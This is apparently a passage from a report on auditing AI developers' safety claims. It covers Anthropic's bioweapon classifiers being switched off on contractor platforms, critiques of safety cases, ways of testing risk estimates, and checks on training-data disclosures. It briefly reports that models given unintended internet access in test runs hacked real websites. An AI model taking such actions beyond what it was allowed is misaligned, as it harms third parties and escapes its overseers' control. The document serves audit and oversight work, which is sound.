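Anthropic's August report disclosed that a premise of its earlier safety argument had been false. Since May 2025, the company had relied on classifiers to block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the report revealed that until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even someone seeking to make an existing type of weapon.

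A software flag meant for internal use caused this by switching off both the blocking and the logging. The February report had not addressed these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since corrected its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low".

To find the problem, an auditor would have had to compare the number of exchanges the classifiers screened with the servers' own count, because the unprotected exchanges never entered the classifiers' logs. Token counts can reveal missing test runs in a similar way. The auditor could also list every route to the model, including those for staff and contractors, and test each one with a harmless message that the classifiers should block.

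Anthropic searched for misuse afterwards by having Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 of the other 440 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the 378 deliberate tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Estimating how much misuse the model missed would also require checking a random sample of the unflagged transcripts.

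Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It is more concerned that similar gaps may exist. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that this is the right concern and cites another failure that went unnoticed for a long time. In 141,006 test runs, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records.

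These failures make it harder to accept premises like "we would have noticed". An auditor should test such a premise, for example by planting a harmless violation and timing how long the company takes to find it.

### Whether arguing for safety hides danger

The main criticism of safety cases is that people who set out to show that a system is safe stop looking for ways in which it is dangerous. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this argument in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People notice and remember evidence that fits what they already believe, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Engineers already try to build safe systems and believe they have succeeded, so Leveson wants safety analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe.

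In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. They treated the work as paperwork, leaving about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. A careful reading could have prevented the accident, because these gaps were visible in the document.

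The survey of Anthropic's staff shows a milder form of the same problem. Anthropic went back to the five people whose answers suggested danger, but METR mentions no similar follow-up with the 11 whose answers were reassuring. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. But if a company double-checks only the answers that would delay a release, errors in the reassuring answers go uncorrected, even when everyone involved is honest.

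Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has made a related criticism of safety cases for AI. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence.

Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", which argue from the risks, and some AI researchers want developers to prepare both. Feakins and colleagues note that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases. They would keep the safety case but base it on a systematic search for hazards that starts before training. They think most AI safety cases come too late, because developers test a finished model and then argue that they found nothing alarming. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. The comparison is imperfect because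 engineers understand why a wing holds much better than anyone understands why a language model behaves well. But a developer can still document its choice of training data, the behavior it rewarded and the hazards it considered, and an auditor can check those records.

A more direct way to address the bias is to use outside reviewers whose explicit job is to find flaws in the case, as Barrett and colleagues recommend. METR's work shows that this can work. Its questions led Anthropic to correct a statement about training and revealed that a survey could not support its conclusion. But reviewers can find problems only in the parts they examine, and METR's May review did not cover the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, where the contractor platforms should have appeared. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can order an external review of the risk reports, but had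 not ordered one for the August report.

Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 to review the misalignment section and gave it access to internal messages, documents and code. In 24 minutes the model produced criticisms that the company called fair, including that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". An AI reviewer can read far more internal material than an outside team with a few weeks. But Mythos 5 was not an independent reviewer, because it was one of the models under assessment.

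The remaining safeguard is to keep the case up to date while the system is in use. Goemans and colleagues ask developers to attach a procedure for revising the case when circumstances change. Anthropic made such a revision when it corrected its February rating, but the public learned of it four months after the unprotected traffic ended. The August report covered events only up to July 15, so it omitted Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released later. A useful procedure would name the events that reopen the case, such as a new model, a safeguard failure or a better elicitation method, and set a deadline for revising the case after each one. The auditor can then compare the dates of those events with the dates of the revisions.

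## Records, measurements and valuation estimates

Anthropic's correction of its February risk rating made three kinds of statement: a software flag had switched off the classifiers on the contractor platforms, contractors had generated around 133 million exchanges there, and the risk in February had been "low" and not "very low". An auditor can look up the flag in the configuration history and recount the exchanges from the server logs. The risk isn't recorded in any log, so someone had to judge how many contractors might have wanted a weapon, how much the model would have helped them and what harm would have followed.

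The state of the flag is a matter of *record*. The count is a *measurement*, a number computed from records by a stated procedure. The rating is a *valuation estimate*, a number or grade for risk, worth or benefit that depends on assumptions as well as records.

| | Example | What makes it wrong | What an auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | This run took place, with this model | Someone invented, altered, mislabeled or left out an entry | It is true or false |
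| Measurement | The model succeeded in 40% of runs | Faulty records, faulty arithmetic, or a procedure other than the stated one | It does or doesn't follow from the records |
| Valuation estimate | The yearly risk is very low, or this dataset is worth $2 million | An unsuitable method, an unreasonable assumption, or a range that omits plausible outcomes | It is reasonable or unreasonable |

Financial auditors make a similar distinction. Their international standard on estimates, ISA 540 (reprinted in full in AASC's *Philippine Standard on Auditing 540 (Revised)*), defines data as information that someone can observe directly or obtain from an outside party. The result of an analysis also counts as data if the technique has a well-established theoretical basis and so leaves little to judgment. Otherwise it is an assumption. By that test, a success rate over 1,000 runs is data, but a yearly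 risk of catastrophe derived from that rate is not.

### What a dataset is worth

Suppose a developer trains a model on two sources of text, A and B, and wants to know how much each contributed. The model's accuracy on a test is 50% with neither source, 70% with either one alone and 72% with both. These four numbers are measurements, subject to sampling error.

Removing A from the full set costs 2 points. Adding A to a model that has no data gains 20. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, takes the average over every order in which the developer could add the sources:

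value of A = average over all orders of (accuracy just after adding A − accuracy just before).

Whichever of sources A and B comes first adds 20 points, and the other adds 2. Averaging over the two orders gives each source a value of (20 + 2) / 2 = 11 points, and the two values add up to the total gain of 22.

The figures 2, 20 and 11 are all correct, but they measure different things. The developer would lose 2 points if A's owner withdrew the data, while a competitor with no other data would gain 20 points from buying it. The figure of 11 is one way to split the credit. In a negotiation, the owner will prefer to quote 20 and the developer 2. The developer trained on A whichever figure is used, so an auditor who reads that a source "contributed little" cannot tell from that whether the developer used it.

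A source's Shapley value can also change when the source itself stays the same. Suppose A's owner supplies the same data a second time under another name, C, and the copy adds no accuracy when the developer already has A. Of the six orders now possible, A adds 20 points in the two where it comes first, 2 points in the order B, A, C, and nothing in the other three, so its value falls to 42 / 6 = 7. C is also worth 7, and B's value falls to 8. The owner of A now gets 14 points of credit instead of 11 for the same text. An auditor who checks only the arithmetic will find no mistake, but the duplicate shows up in the records, for example when two files have the same hash.

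An exact calculation also requires training a model on every combination of sources, which means four models for two sources and more than a million for 20. Developers of large models therefore have to approximate, perhaps by training small models on a sample of the combinations, and then assume that the results carry over. Setting a price in dollars requires a further assumption about how much revenue a point of accuracy will bring in.

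### Multiplying uncertain factors

Risk estimates usually have more parts, and most of the parts are harder to measure than accuracy. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyberattack, with and without help from AI. For each kind they multiplied four factors:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

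Nine cybersecurity experts estimated AI's effect on one kind of attack in two rounds, with a discussion in between. Language models playing experts estimated its effect on the other kinds. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly drew a random value from each of the four factors' ranges and multiplied the values to obtain a range for the total. In seven of the nine cases, the estimated damage was higher with the AI of the time than without it. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet.

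An invented example shows why the range becomes so wide. Suppose the best guesses are 50 attackers, four attempts each per year, a 5% chance of success per attempt and $2 million of damage per success. Multiplying these gives an estimate of $20 million in damage a year. Suppose also that each factor has a 90% chance of being between a third and three times its best guess. That is modest uncertainty, given that attackers don't publish statistics.

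If all four factors were at the top of their ranges, the damage would be 3⁴ = 81 times the best guess. When the factors are independent, high values of some tend to offset low values of others, so the 90% range runs from the best guess divided by 9 to the best guess times 9 (3^√4 = 9). This assumes that each factor follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. When the factors rise and fall together, they don't offset each other, and the range runs from the best guess divided by 81 to the best guess times 81.

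| Assumption | Best guess | 90% range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The factors are independent | $20 million | $2.2 million to $180 million | About $49 million |
| The factors move together | $20 million | $0.25 million to $1.6 billion | About $700 million |

The averages exceed the best guess because a few very bad possibilities outweigh many mild ones. One assumption about how the factors are related changes the average roughly 14-fold, even when the best guesses and the range of each factor stay the same. Modelers often make this assumption for convenience. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, found that most current models treat their factors as independent, usually without justification. But an AI model that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at hiding it. Modeling the links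 takes work because five factors have ten pairs that might be related, and ten factors have 45.

Knowing one factor precisely would still leave a wide range. If an experiment established that the chance of success was exactly 5%, the range with independent factors would narrow only to between $3 million and $134 million. Murray and colleagues similarly found that no single factor accounted for most of the uncertainty in their totals.

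### How far a trial is from a risk estimate

Hong and colleagues ran a trial comparing how many novices completed the core steps of making a virus with and without chatbots. It is among the best measurements available for any such factor. Its records include chat logs, search histories, attendance and laboratory readings of the samples participants submitted. An independent statistician assigned people to groups using a public source of random numbers, so an outsider could check the assignment.

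Even here, the measurement depends on the procedure. Twenty-five of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions. If they count as failures, 68.8% of the chatbot group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in the chatbots' favor about 6% of the time. Among the 128 who attended regularly, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and chance alone would produce that gap 2.5% of the time. Many researchers call a result significant when this probability is below 5%, so whether the result is significant depends on whom the analyst counts. Hong and colleagues treated the count of all participants as the main one. After the trial ended, but before anyone analyzing the results knew who had been in which group, they also lowered the threshold for success at producing the virus. An auditor should look for such changes and check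 their dates.

The trial also tested expert estimates, which is rare. Specialists and practiced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the chatbot group would complete the core steps. The chatbot figure was about five times the actual rate. So few people finished that the data are still consistent with the predicted ratio of 2.25 between the groups. The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so developers would be misusing it if they cited it as proof of no effect. Critics would also be misusing it if they cited the 27% forecast as a result.

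Estimating a yearly risk from this trial would require many numbers that it did not produce, including the number of people who want to cause mass harm, the chance that someone stops them and the number of victims. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps as separate tasks, some of them simplified. They were mostly undergraduates who could work on the tasks only during the sessions. But 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded an image, and a determined attacker might use the models better. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". A developer who puts the trial's pooled estimate of a 1.4-fold improvement into a risk model is assuming that the estimate for these students also applies to terrorists.

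### How financial auditors test estimates

Company accounts contain many estimates, such as the cost of a pending lawsuit, the loans that borrowers will not repay, or the fair value of an asset, which is roughly the price it would fetch in an ordinary sale. The size of an estimate does not show how uncertain it is. ICAEW, the accountancy body for England and Wales, compares a £2 million property that already has a firm offer with a £5,000 tax bill that will become £100,000 if the company loses a dispute. The tax bill is smaller but far more uncertain. Similarly, a "very low" estimate of AI risk may be the most uncertain estimate in an audit file.

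The American standard (PCAOB's *AS 2501*) and ISA 540 allow auditors the same three approaches to an estimate, alone or in combination: testing how the company made it, making an independent one, or looking at what happened later.

To test the company's process, the auditor examines the method, the data and the significant assumptions. Under AS 2501, an assumption is ordinarily significant if a small change in it moves the result, if it is open to manipulation, if nobody can observe it, or if it depends on what the company intends to do. In the cyber example, the auditor can check a test score against its traces and rerun the simulation, which amounts to redoing the arithmetic. But PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025) lists asking questions and redoing the arithmetic, without further work on the assumptions, among the common failures of auditors of smaller companies.

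Estimating real-world risk from a score is hard. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion to the cyber study, asks experts to suppose that a certain task is the hardest one a model can solve. They then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with that model would be to develop a given type of malware. An auditor can check who the experts were, what they knew and whether they gave reasons, but has no observed rate to compare with their estimates. There is also no agreed method. Jackson and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice requires "state of the art" risk modeling but does not define it.

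Assumptions about the developer's own conduct are easier to test. If the estimate assumes that the developer would withdraw a dangerous model within a day, an auditor could follow AS 2501 and examine whether the developer has carried out its stated intentions before, what its written plans contain, and whether it has the means and the legal freedom to act.

An auditor can make an independent estimate using a different model, or the company's model with other assumptions. If the estimate is a range, the auditor needs evidence for both ends. AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, the Australian guidance on ISA 540, explains that if the company's figure falls outside the range, it is misstated by the difference between that figure and the nearest end. The range may legitimately be several times wider than the error that would matter to a reader, as happens in banking and insurance.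 The company's disclosure of the uncertainty then becomes more important.

With AI risk, the range can be so wide that this approach rules out few estimates. An auditor whose range runs from $2.2 million to $180 million could not call either $3 million or $150 million a misstatement. The auditor can still look for bias across several estimates. If a developer's figures for eight models all fall in the lower half of the auditor's ranges, chance is a poor explanation, since the probability of eight fair coin tosses all coming up heads is 1 in 256. Shared assumptions could also produce the pattern, so the auditor should examine those before alleging bias.

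Independence is hard to achieve too. PCAOB staff warn that auditors tend to anchor on management's figure, so someone auditing an AI developer should write down their own estimate before seeing the developer's. Few experts know both AI and the relevant kind of attack, and the auditor may end up consulting the same people as the developer. Replacing experts with language models may change the estimate. In the one case where Murray and colleagues compared the models with people, the models' estimate of total risk was lower and had less stated uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues argue that using AI models to estimate the danger of AI models is circular.

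Auditors can check a valuation against later events. If a company values a building at $5 million in December and sells it for $3 million in January, the sale is strong evidence that the valuation was too high, provided that conditions did not change in between. Auditors also compare earlier estimates with their outcomes, though ISA 540 cautions that an estimate that proved wrong may still have been appropriate given the information available at the time.

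Estimates of catastrophic AI risk usually can't be tested the way a later sale tests a valuation. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that the yearly risk of some catastrophe is 1% or 0.1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 90% in the first case and 99% in the second. After ten such years, the auditor's confidence in the lower figure should rise only from 50% to 52%, and the model will be long obsolete. Months of uneventful deployment gave METR more informative evidence about whether Opus 4.6 could automate research, because that ability would probably have become visible.

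Later events can test parts of an estimate even when they can't test all of it. The trial with novices tested a forecast of how many would succeed. Fraud reports can test a forecast of the number of scams, and a planted violation can test how fast a developer notices misuse. Near misses could serve the same purpose, but Jackson and colleagues point out that they are not well documented, so a developer that logs them systematically gives later auditors something to check.

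### Whether an estimate belongs in the evidence file

One position is that risk estimates do not belong with hashed logs and repeated tests, because filing them together makes the estimates look as solid as the logs and tests. Jackson and colleagues warn that detailed models built on poor data can give a false sense of accuracy. Many models also cover only some of the ways harm could happen, so their totals are closer to lower bounds. A lower bound can help a developer choose between safeguards, but it cannot show that a system is safe. A developer that dislikes a result can also usually find a defensible assumption that changes it.

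The opposing argument is that a company deciding whether to release a model acts on an estimate of the risk even if it refuses to state one, and nobody else can examine an unstated estimate. Murray and colleagues argue that without an estimate of risk, as opposed to capability, nobody can tell how much a safeguard achieves or whether it is enough. Published numbers also let experts find the exact factor on which they disagree. Jackson and colleagues observe that waiting for proof that a risk model is right is not an option, because the proof would be the disaster that the model is meant to help prevent. They also note that two risk models may give very different estimates of the damage and still rank the safeguards in the same order, which may be all that a decision requires.

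Both arguments are right about different uses. An estimate is poor evidence for any other claim, and an auditor should never cite one to show that something happened or that a model lacks an ability. But the estimate is also a claim by the developer, often the one on which the release depended, and the auditor should examine it as such. It should be in the file, separate from the records and measurements, if it meets four conditions:

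- **Method.** The developer states the formula, the scenarios it covers and leaves out, and how the factors depend on one another, in enough detail for someone else to recompute the result.
- **Inputs.** The developer labels each input as a record, a measurement or a judgment, and names the source. For a judgment, that means who made it and why.
- **Range.** The developer gives a range and shows how far it moves under other reasonable assumptions.
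- **A way to be proved wrong.** The developer names in advance an observation that would count against the estimate, and a date for checking.

The invented cyber estimate could meet the last condition through one of its parts, the implied number of successful attacks per year. That number is about ten, with a 90% range of roughly 1.5 to 67 if the factors are independent. If investigators confirmed 100 such attacks in a year, the estimate would almost certainly be too low. A count of two would be weaker evidence that the estimate was too high, because victims often keep attacks secret.

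An estimate that meets the conditions is still an estimate, and the auditor's wording should reflect that. For company forecasts, an Australian standard from the AUASB permits only limited assurance on the underlying assumptions, so the auditor typically states that it found no reason to think them unreasonable. The opinion should also expire, and Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to list their assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them fails. For a risk estimate, any event that should reopen a safety case would be enough to end the opinion. If a developer says only that a risk is "very low", without giving a range or saying what would count against that claim, the auditor should report it as the developer's opinion.

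## What developers state about training data and the papers behind it

Outsiders rarely see a developer's records of which files it used to train a model. Instead, they see an attestation, which may be a sentence in a system card, a clause in a contract or a legally required form. Authors rely on attestations to find out whether a developer copied their books. A safety case may also depend on one, if the developer argues that removing dangerous papers from the training data made its model harmless.

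### What the claims assert

| Claim | Example | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A source was used | "We trained on this news archive" | The archive's files in the training set, with download records | No trace of the files in storage or in the training logs |
| A source was not used | "We used no medical records" | A search of the whole training set by someone who can recognize such records | One medical record |
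| The list is complete | "We used these 12 datasets and nothing else" | Records of everything that entered training | One unlisted dataset |
| The data was lawfully obtained | "We collected all our data legally" | Licenses, contracts, consent forms and a legal analysis | A source that required permission the developer didn't have |
| Dangerous material was filtered out | "We removed papers on making pathogens" | The filter's code, its logs and its measured error rate | Such papers in the filtered data |
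| Test questions were kept out | "The model never saw this exam" | A search for the questions, including reworded and translated copies | A copy of the questions |

A developer can show that it used a source by producing a few files and their records, but to show that it did not use one, it has to account for everything else it used. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that verifying that a developer has reported all its data is very difficult when nobody knows which missing data to look for. In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) distinguish verifying that a developer used a dataset from verifying that it used no other. For example, a developer could train on a private collection before training on the declared dataset, so its claim to have used the declared dataset would be true but its claim to have used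 nothing else would be false.

Sampling can't establish that a training set contains no documents of a given kind. Suppose a training set has 10 billion documents, and an auditor reads 3,000 at random without finding a medical record. By the 3/*n* rule, the auditor can be 95% confident that medical records make up less than 0.1% of the set, but it could still contain almost 10 million of them.

A claim that training data excludes something is easier to test when it names a specific source, such as "no file from this hospital's database". "No medical records" is harder to test because people describe their diagnoses on public forums, and those posts may or may not count as records. Even with a specific claim, an inspector who searches for exact strings will miss paraphrases, translations and copies with typing errors. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models reproduced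 texts even though the training data contained none of the original word sequences. A developer that removes only exact matches of test questions may therefore leave the answers in the training data.

Claims that data was included can also mislead. Shen and colleagues report that after American food companies had to label sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies ran little risk of a penalty for overreporting. A developer could similarly list thousands of sources and make the few that matter hard to find.

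Some developers say only that they obtained their data lawfully, which is a legal conclusion. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), an analysis of what AI vendors tell public agencies, quotes one company, which sells software for detecting objects in cities, as answering that its datasets "have been collected and trained legally and exceeding industry best-practice standards". This answer illustrates the lowest of three grades for disclosure. An auditor can't test it as it stands, but can ask whether the company had a license for each dataset it bought and whether its crawler (the program that copies web pages) obeyed each website's robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may copy. A court may have to decide whether the company needed permission at all.

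### The EU's public summary

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, even an open-source one, to publish a summary of the model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form for this summary. The summary covers every stage of training, and its level of detail depends on the data source.

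| Source of data | What the developer has to state |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, meaning more than 3% of the public data of its type (text, images, audio or video), and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether any such license exists, and for which types of content |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
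| Web pages the developer crawled | The crawler's name and behavior, the dates, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| Users' data | Whether it was used, and from which products |
| Output of other AI models | The names of models on the market, and information about any others |

The developer reports the total amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. It does not have to disclose the proportions in which it mixed its sources. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* objects that the Commission chose these broad ranges over the precise figures the group had proposed. The Commission answers that the Act calls for a summary that is comprehensive but not technically detailed, and that developers have trade secrets to protect.

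The form is of limited use to someone who wants to know whether a developer used a particular work. If a developer crawled 10 million domains, it would list one million, and a small blog would probably be among the other nine million. The Commission recommends but does not require that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they used an unlisted domain. The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether the developer used a particular work.

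OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) completes the form but reveals little. In the field for domain names, OpenAI lists categories such as government resources and document-hosting services. It names Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, without stating which of the archive's many versions it used. On commercial licenses, it ticks "Other" rather than "Yes" or "No". It answers "No" when asked whether it trained on users' interactions with the model, then states that it may have trained on interactions with ChatGPT and Codex. Both answers can be true because GPT-6 Astra had no public users before its release, but the "No" is misleading on its own.

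OpenAI gives the period of collection as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but the company was founded in December 2015. It may have acquired an older archive, or it may have given the dates of the pages instead of the dates on which it copied them. An auditor should ask who collected the early pages and under what rules, because OpenAI names only one crawler, GPTBot, and its account of crawler behavior concerns that one.

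### How well developers comply in Europe

This obligation took effect in August 2025 along with the AI Act's other rules for these models, a year before enforcement began. Models on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Developers were slow to start publishing summaries. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) argued that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released models in the EU without a meaningful summary.

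The following month, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries and found only five documents to assess. None came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI, the six prominent developers they checked first. They scored each document on up to 242 items. For transparency, the summary for Apertus, a Swiss public model, scored 92.9%, and a document Microsoft published with its Phi-4 model scored 33.3%. Microsoft had answered a question about the data it used by writing that it follows the laws on personal information. Blankvoort and colleagues were not sure that Microsoft meant the document as an official summary.

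More summaries appeared as enforcement began. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group where two of those authors work, reported on August 7 that no developer had named the websites it crawled. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* counted 80 summaries and 46 models that apparently still lacked one. GPT-6 Astra's summary received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while Pleias, a small developer, received an A+ for both. The lab also reports that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

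These grades measure how well a developer filled in the form. The graders had only public documents, so a false "No" would earn the same marks as a true one. Answering "No" would also save the developer work by letting it skip the questions that follow. Maynard, who compared several summaries, found that Google had answered only three of the six questions about sources, and cautions that a blank means "not stated" rather than "No".

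### California's AB 2013

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to generative AI that is publicly available to Californians. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers twelve topics, according to a federal court quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The topics include the data's sources, whether it contains copyrighted works or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and how the developer cleaned it. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

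Shen and colleagues consider the law hard to enforce. It sets no standard format, makes no agency responsible and does not mention audits. They expect the attorney general to rely on California's Unfair Competition Law. The penalty under that law is at most $2,500 per violation, compared with up to €15 million or 3% of turnover in the EU. Private plaintiffs would have to show that the missing disclosure cost them money, which is harder than showing that the developer used their work. An honest disclosure can also expose a developer to a copyright suit that costs far more than the penalty for not disclosing.

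xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued to block the law in December 2025. It argued that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A federal judge refused on March 4, 2026, to suspend enforcement while the case continues (PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) covers the ruling). He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, which, as Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) stresses, is not a ruling that the law is constitutional. On appeal, California has argued that the law only makes companies give consumers factual information about a product, as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. On November 18, xAI asked the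 appeals court to reverse the judge's decision. Popular AI found no ruling as of November 28, so the law remains in force. Meanwhile, xAI has published an EU summary for Grok 4.5.

### Datasheets and bills of materials

Developers may keep more detailed documentation internally. In a datasheet, a format that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, a dataset's creators answer a fixed set of questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, which uses suit it, how they distribute it and who maintains it. Provenance standards, such as those of the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, put such information into standard fields for origin, date, collection method and license.

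A bill of materials lists all of a product's components in a form a computer can read. SPDX and CycloneDX, two widely used formats for software, now have fields for AI models and datasets. An entry can give a dataset's supplier, version, license and hash. A program can compare the bill with the developer's stored files, which it can't easily do with a narrative summary.

All these formats are voluntary, and neither the EU's form nor AB 2013 requires them. Their accuracy depends on whoever fills them in. A bill that omits a dataset can still look complete, and errors can pass from one document to the next, as when a developer copies a dataset's incorrect license information into its own bill. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of widely used datasets that found ambiguous or missing license information.

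### Matching the list against the records

Mandatory labels can be wrong when nobody checks them. Shen and colleagues recall that when the US Food and Drug Administration tested random food products in 1994, 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. An auditor has to check a training-data list in both directions. Asking for the files and papers behind each entry shows whether the stated sources are real. Checking whether the list accounts for each payment, crawl and stored dataset in the company's records can uncover omissions, just as later payments can reveal an unpaid bill missing from the ledger.

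| Record | What the auditor compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl logs | Sites and dates with the summary, and pages copied with each site's robots.txt at the time | Pages that another company collected |
| Licenses | The works, period and uses that each contract allows | A seller who had no right to sell |
| Purchase records | Payments to data suppliers with the list | Free data, and exchanges without payment |
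| Storage inventories | Every dataset that the training software could read with the list | Data that staff deleted or kept elsewhere |
| Filtering code and logs | The version that ran, and how many documents went in and came out | Documents the filter failed to recognize |
| Computing accounts | The computing used with the size of the model and the stated amount of data | Small sources |

The auditor can also write to data suppliers and ask what they delivered. Their answers come from outside the company, and some suppliers will remember a sale missing from the developer's list.

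The check on computing uses a rule of thumb. For a model that applies all its parameters (the numbers it adjusts in training) to every token,

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Suppose a developer states it trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Training should take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If the accounts show 7.5 × 10²⁴, the excess is enough to process another 2.5 trillion tokens. The developer may have restarted a failed run, gone through some of the data twice, or used a source that isn't on the list. This check can't find a small source. Ten million medical records of 1,000 tokens each come to 10 billion tokens, or 0.1% of the stated total, and ordinary variation in the accounts would hide them.

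To verify a claim about filtering, an auditor should test the filter as well as check the documents. OpenAI states that its measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules and classifiers, which doesn't commit it to having used either one. The auditor should find the log that shows which filter ran on which files. Having the code is not enough, because a filter can be switched off, as a software flag had done to the classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms. The auditor can then add 200 known papers on pathogens to a copy of the raw data and run the filter. If it catches 190, its detection rate is about 95%. If the raw data contained 20,000 such papers, about 1,000 would have remained, so the developer could truthfully state that it had filtered the data, but not that it had removed all the papers.

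Finally, the auditor samples the data. The auditor should choose the sample from the files that the training software read, since the raw collection may differ. A random sample is good for checking proportions, such as the share of computer code or AI-generated text. A targeted search works better for rare material. For example, an auditor looking for medical records could search every file for patient numbers and hospital letterheads, then read the matches. This search requires the full training set, which an auditor gets only at AAL-3 and above.

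A developer can make an exclusion claim easier to audit by describing how it removed the data. For example, it could write, "We searched the final training files for patient records with this program on this date and deleted every match." The auditor can then check the log, rerun the program and measure how many records it misses.

### Fixing a dataset with a Merkle tree

All these comparisons assume that the auditor sees the dataset as it was when training began. A developer can commit to its contents with a single hash, as with the list committed in March, but the auditor needs the whole dataset to check that hash. A Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, lets the auditor check one file without the rest of the dataset.

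Suppose the dataset consists of file A (web pages), B (books), C (a news archive) and D (computer code). The developer hashes each file to get *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and then combines the hashes:

*ab* = SHA-256(*a* followed by *b*)

*cd* = SHA-256(*c* followed by *d*)

root = SHA-256(*ab* followed by *cd*)

The developer sends the auditor the root hash before training. If anyone later changes a comma in file D, then *d* changes, and so do *cd* and the root. The root hash therefore commits the developer to the contents of all four files.

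Suppose the auditor wants to confirm that the news archive, file C, belongs to the set. The developer hands over C and two hashes, *d* and *ab*. The auditor hashes C to get *c*, combines it with *d* to get *cd*, combines *ab* with *cd*, and compares the result with the root received before training. If they match, C was in the set, and the auditor has confirmed this without seeing A, B or D. As with other commitments, the developer needs to add a random string to a file with easily guessed contents before hashing it.

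The method works for very large datasets because doubling the number of files adds only one hash to the proof. For a billion files, the developer must supply 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

A Merkle tree can also support a narrow kind of exclusion claim. If the developer sorts the file hashes in numerical order, it can prove that a file is absent by showing the two adjacent hashes between which that file's hash would fall. The auditor first has to confirm that the whole tree is sorted. The proof rules out only an exact copy of the file, because adding a single space to a book's text changes its hash.

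In Akgül and colleagues' design, the commitment covers the files, each source's license, and the steps used to prepare the data, so a developer cannot quietly replace a license after a dispute begins.

A matching root proves that nobody has changed the committed set since the auditor received the root. It doesn't prove that the licenses are valid, that the descriptions are accurate, or that the developer trained the model on those four files or only on them. A developer could commit to A, B, C and D, train on a fifth file as well, and pass every Merkle check. Evidence about the fifth file has to come from statistical tests on the finished model or from proof that the training run used only the listed data.

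## Testing a model for signs of its training data

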